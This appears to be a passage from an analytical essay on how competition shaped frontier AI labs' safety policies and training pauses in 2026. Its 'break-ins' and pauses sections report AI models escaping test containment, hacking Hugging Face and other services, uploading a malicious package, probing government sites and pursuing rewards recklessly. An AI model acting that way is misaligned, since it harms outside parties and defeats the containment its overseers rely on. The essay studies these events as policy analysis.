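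The change also made other rules stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. These make it easier for outsiders to see what the company is doing, but they don't commit it to stopping. Version 3.4 of the policy, dated 8 July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tightened its safety rules two months after Anthropic loosened its own. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article on the update of 17 April 2026, the company began tracking some risks before they became critical and raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. If Anthropic's change had set off a race to the bottom, its rivals should have loosened their rules too.

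| Change | Direction | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Exception if a rival lacks safeguards | A rival could raise the risk whatever OpenAI does |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Covers more kinds of risk | Staying ahead of emerging risks |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause, adds risk reports | Competition and a lack of regulation |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Earlier tracking, stricter security | No reference to rivals in accounts of the change |

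Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's September update and credited work with outside experts for it. But a company is unlikely to advertise that it changed its rules because of a rival, so Anthropic's frankness makes its case easier to judge than the others.

### The break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities and was relying on the test environment to contain them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models also compromised parts of its own research systems.

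Anthropic had similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had ignored signs that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

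Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies partly blamed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. A model trained this way can learn to get a high score by cheating or causing harm. Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in, also thought the models were trying to get a high score and had no longer-term scheme.

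These explanations do not establish that competition caused the accidents, since a company with no rivals could also misconfigure a test. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. It now estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run it. A company in a race has a reason to skip monitoring that uses so much computing, although no published record shows OpenAI doing so because of a rival.

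The accidents also show why releasing a model is not closely comparable to fielding a weapon. A missile being tested is usually harmless to people outside the range, but these models broke into strangers' systems during their tests. A developer could therefore take large risks with the models it trains even if it is very careful about which ones it releases.

Employees at frontier AI developers seem to worry that their companies will relax safety rules when rivals move ahead. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted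 training to stop.

This report is consistent with both sides of the argument. The companies showed restraint by holding back products that could have earned a lot of money, but they had also built models that their own employees distrusted. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

### The pauses of summer and autumn

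OpenAI was the first to pause publicly. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, but smaller runs continued. The company cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

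OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. This was the first real test of the rule that OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards. In August, the company had stopped many of Astra's training and testing jobs and let others continue if they met its new security requirements. This arguably complied with the rule, though OpenAI was still putting the safeguards in place while development continued. It did not invoke its exception for reckless rivals.

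Only days before OpenAI's announcement on 18 August, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough and that it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its July accidents. A pause of that length had probably begun before OpenAI's announcement, so each company seems to have stopped mainly because of its own accidents rather than to follow its rival.

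Their employees may also have had some influence. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry thought the letter directly caused the pauses, though the accidents would explain them just as well.

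OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until 1 October. The August security work had evidently not been enough, since this was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

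These pauses resemble the Army's decision in 1958 to stop flying Jupiter missiles until engineers fixed their pumps. They are good evidence that a developer under competitive pressure can stop when a fault is visible and embarrassing, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

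### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's latest delay is more informative because no accident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

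In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also announced that Anthropic would stop general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

| Action in 2026 | Apparent cause | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases a safer version of Mythos, June | Its own fear of the model's hacking ability | OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August for a similar reason |
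| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Hugging Face break-in, Astra's hacking ability | Anthropic disclosed a pause, which had probably begun earlier |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer | Its own break-ins | OpenAI paused too, after a separate accident |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet | No matching pause seems to have followed |
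| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Its own fear, with no accident | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic pauses general release, November | Inadequate filters against misuse | Too early to tell |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) is the source for the June and August releases. No customer or regulator appears to have forced any of the six decisions. This fits the evidence that customers put little pressure on developers over rare disasters.

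Anthropic could also wait more easily than most companies. Karpf, a critic of Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the race models, a leader with a comfortable advantage can choose more safety. An industry-wide slowdown would also help keep the leader in front. Karpf therefore doubts that companies should be trusted to police themselves, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

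Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else, but it doesn't suggest that they considered the delay ruinous.

Although a delay can be expensive for one company, this one may make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous model. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. This is presumably in part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. The estimate depends on a model of future AI progress, so the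 exact number is uncertain.

Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait alone, but Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits Anthropic's caution. Some of the difference may be because the shorter wait is an experiment. The rest is probably caution that Anthropic would accept only if its rivals had to accept it too.

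### Can safety become a selling point?

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

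The theory is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of skilled people, many of whom care about safety. But Amodei gives no figures, and he has a stake in it, since it is part of his case for founding Anthropic. He also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Events in 2026 give him some support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to his September essay, according to Karpf, and OpenAI's October policy paper backed collective action to pace AI development. Nolan thought the two leading companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. But competition helped persuade Anthropic to abandon its promise to pause, which had been one of the industry's best-known responsible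 practices.

### From arms races to AI companies

Several scholars use the history of arms races to warn about AI, but they mostly write about countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AI far more intelligent than people. As in earlier arms races, a country could lose, or the race could start a war. Humanity could also lose control of the AI, in which case neither country would have won.

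Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had made a similar point in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, published in Time in 2023. In an ordinary arms race, a country can hope to benefit from coming first. Grace compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far bank. Everybody might get across by walking carefully, but if one person runs, the ice could break under all of them. On this view, fear that a rival will rush AI development is a poor reason to rush it first.

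The argument depends on how likely disaster is. Somebody who thinks that AI is fairly easy to control, or that a rival would be much more careless, could still conclude that it is safer to come first. Amodei supports slowing down but rejects a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it to start racing.

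In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Abiri adds in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that leads in AI do not last. He cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety rules for a temporary lead makes no sense. The short life of a lead is a good reason for a government not to race, but a narrow gap can also frighten the leader, and it made the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

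Abiri also argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. The research he relies on is largely about environmental rules, and OpenAI's experience points the other way. The company reported that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that disruption came from adding security after an accident, so earlier rules might have caused less of it, but safety measures clearly impose some burden on a frontier developer.

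Unreliability is more dangerous in a race between AI companies than it was in the missile race. The Air Force could make up for unreliable Atlas missiles by aiming several at each target, and an Atlas that failed usually stayed on its launch pad. Extra copies of an AI model that escapes from its tests would only add to the danger.

In another respect, the problem should be easier to stop among companies than among armies. A government can impose the same rules on every company in its territory, but no authority can order two rival armies to test their weapons properly. A company that wants to be careful would then have less reason to fear being the only one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that companies may need the government's help to coordinate, because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult.

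Rivalry between countries makes such rules harder to pass. Abiri describes how politicians and AI companies have used the threat of China to argue against regulation. In 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". A national rule could stop American companies from undercutting each other's safety standards, but it would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind.
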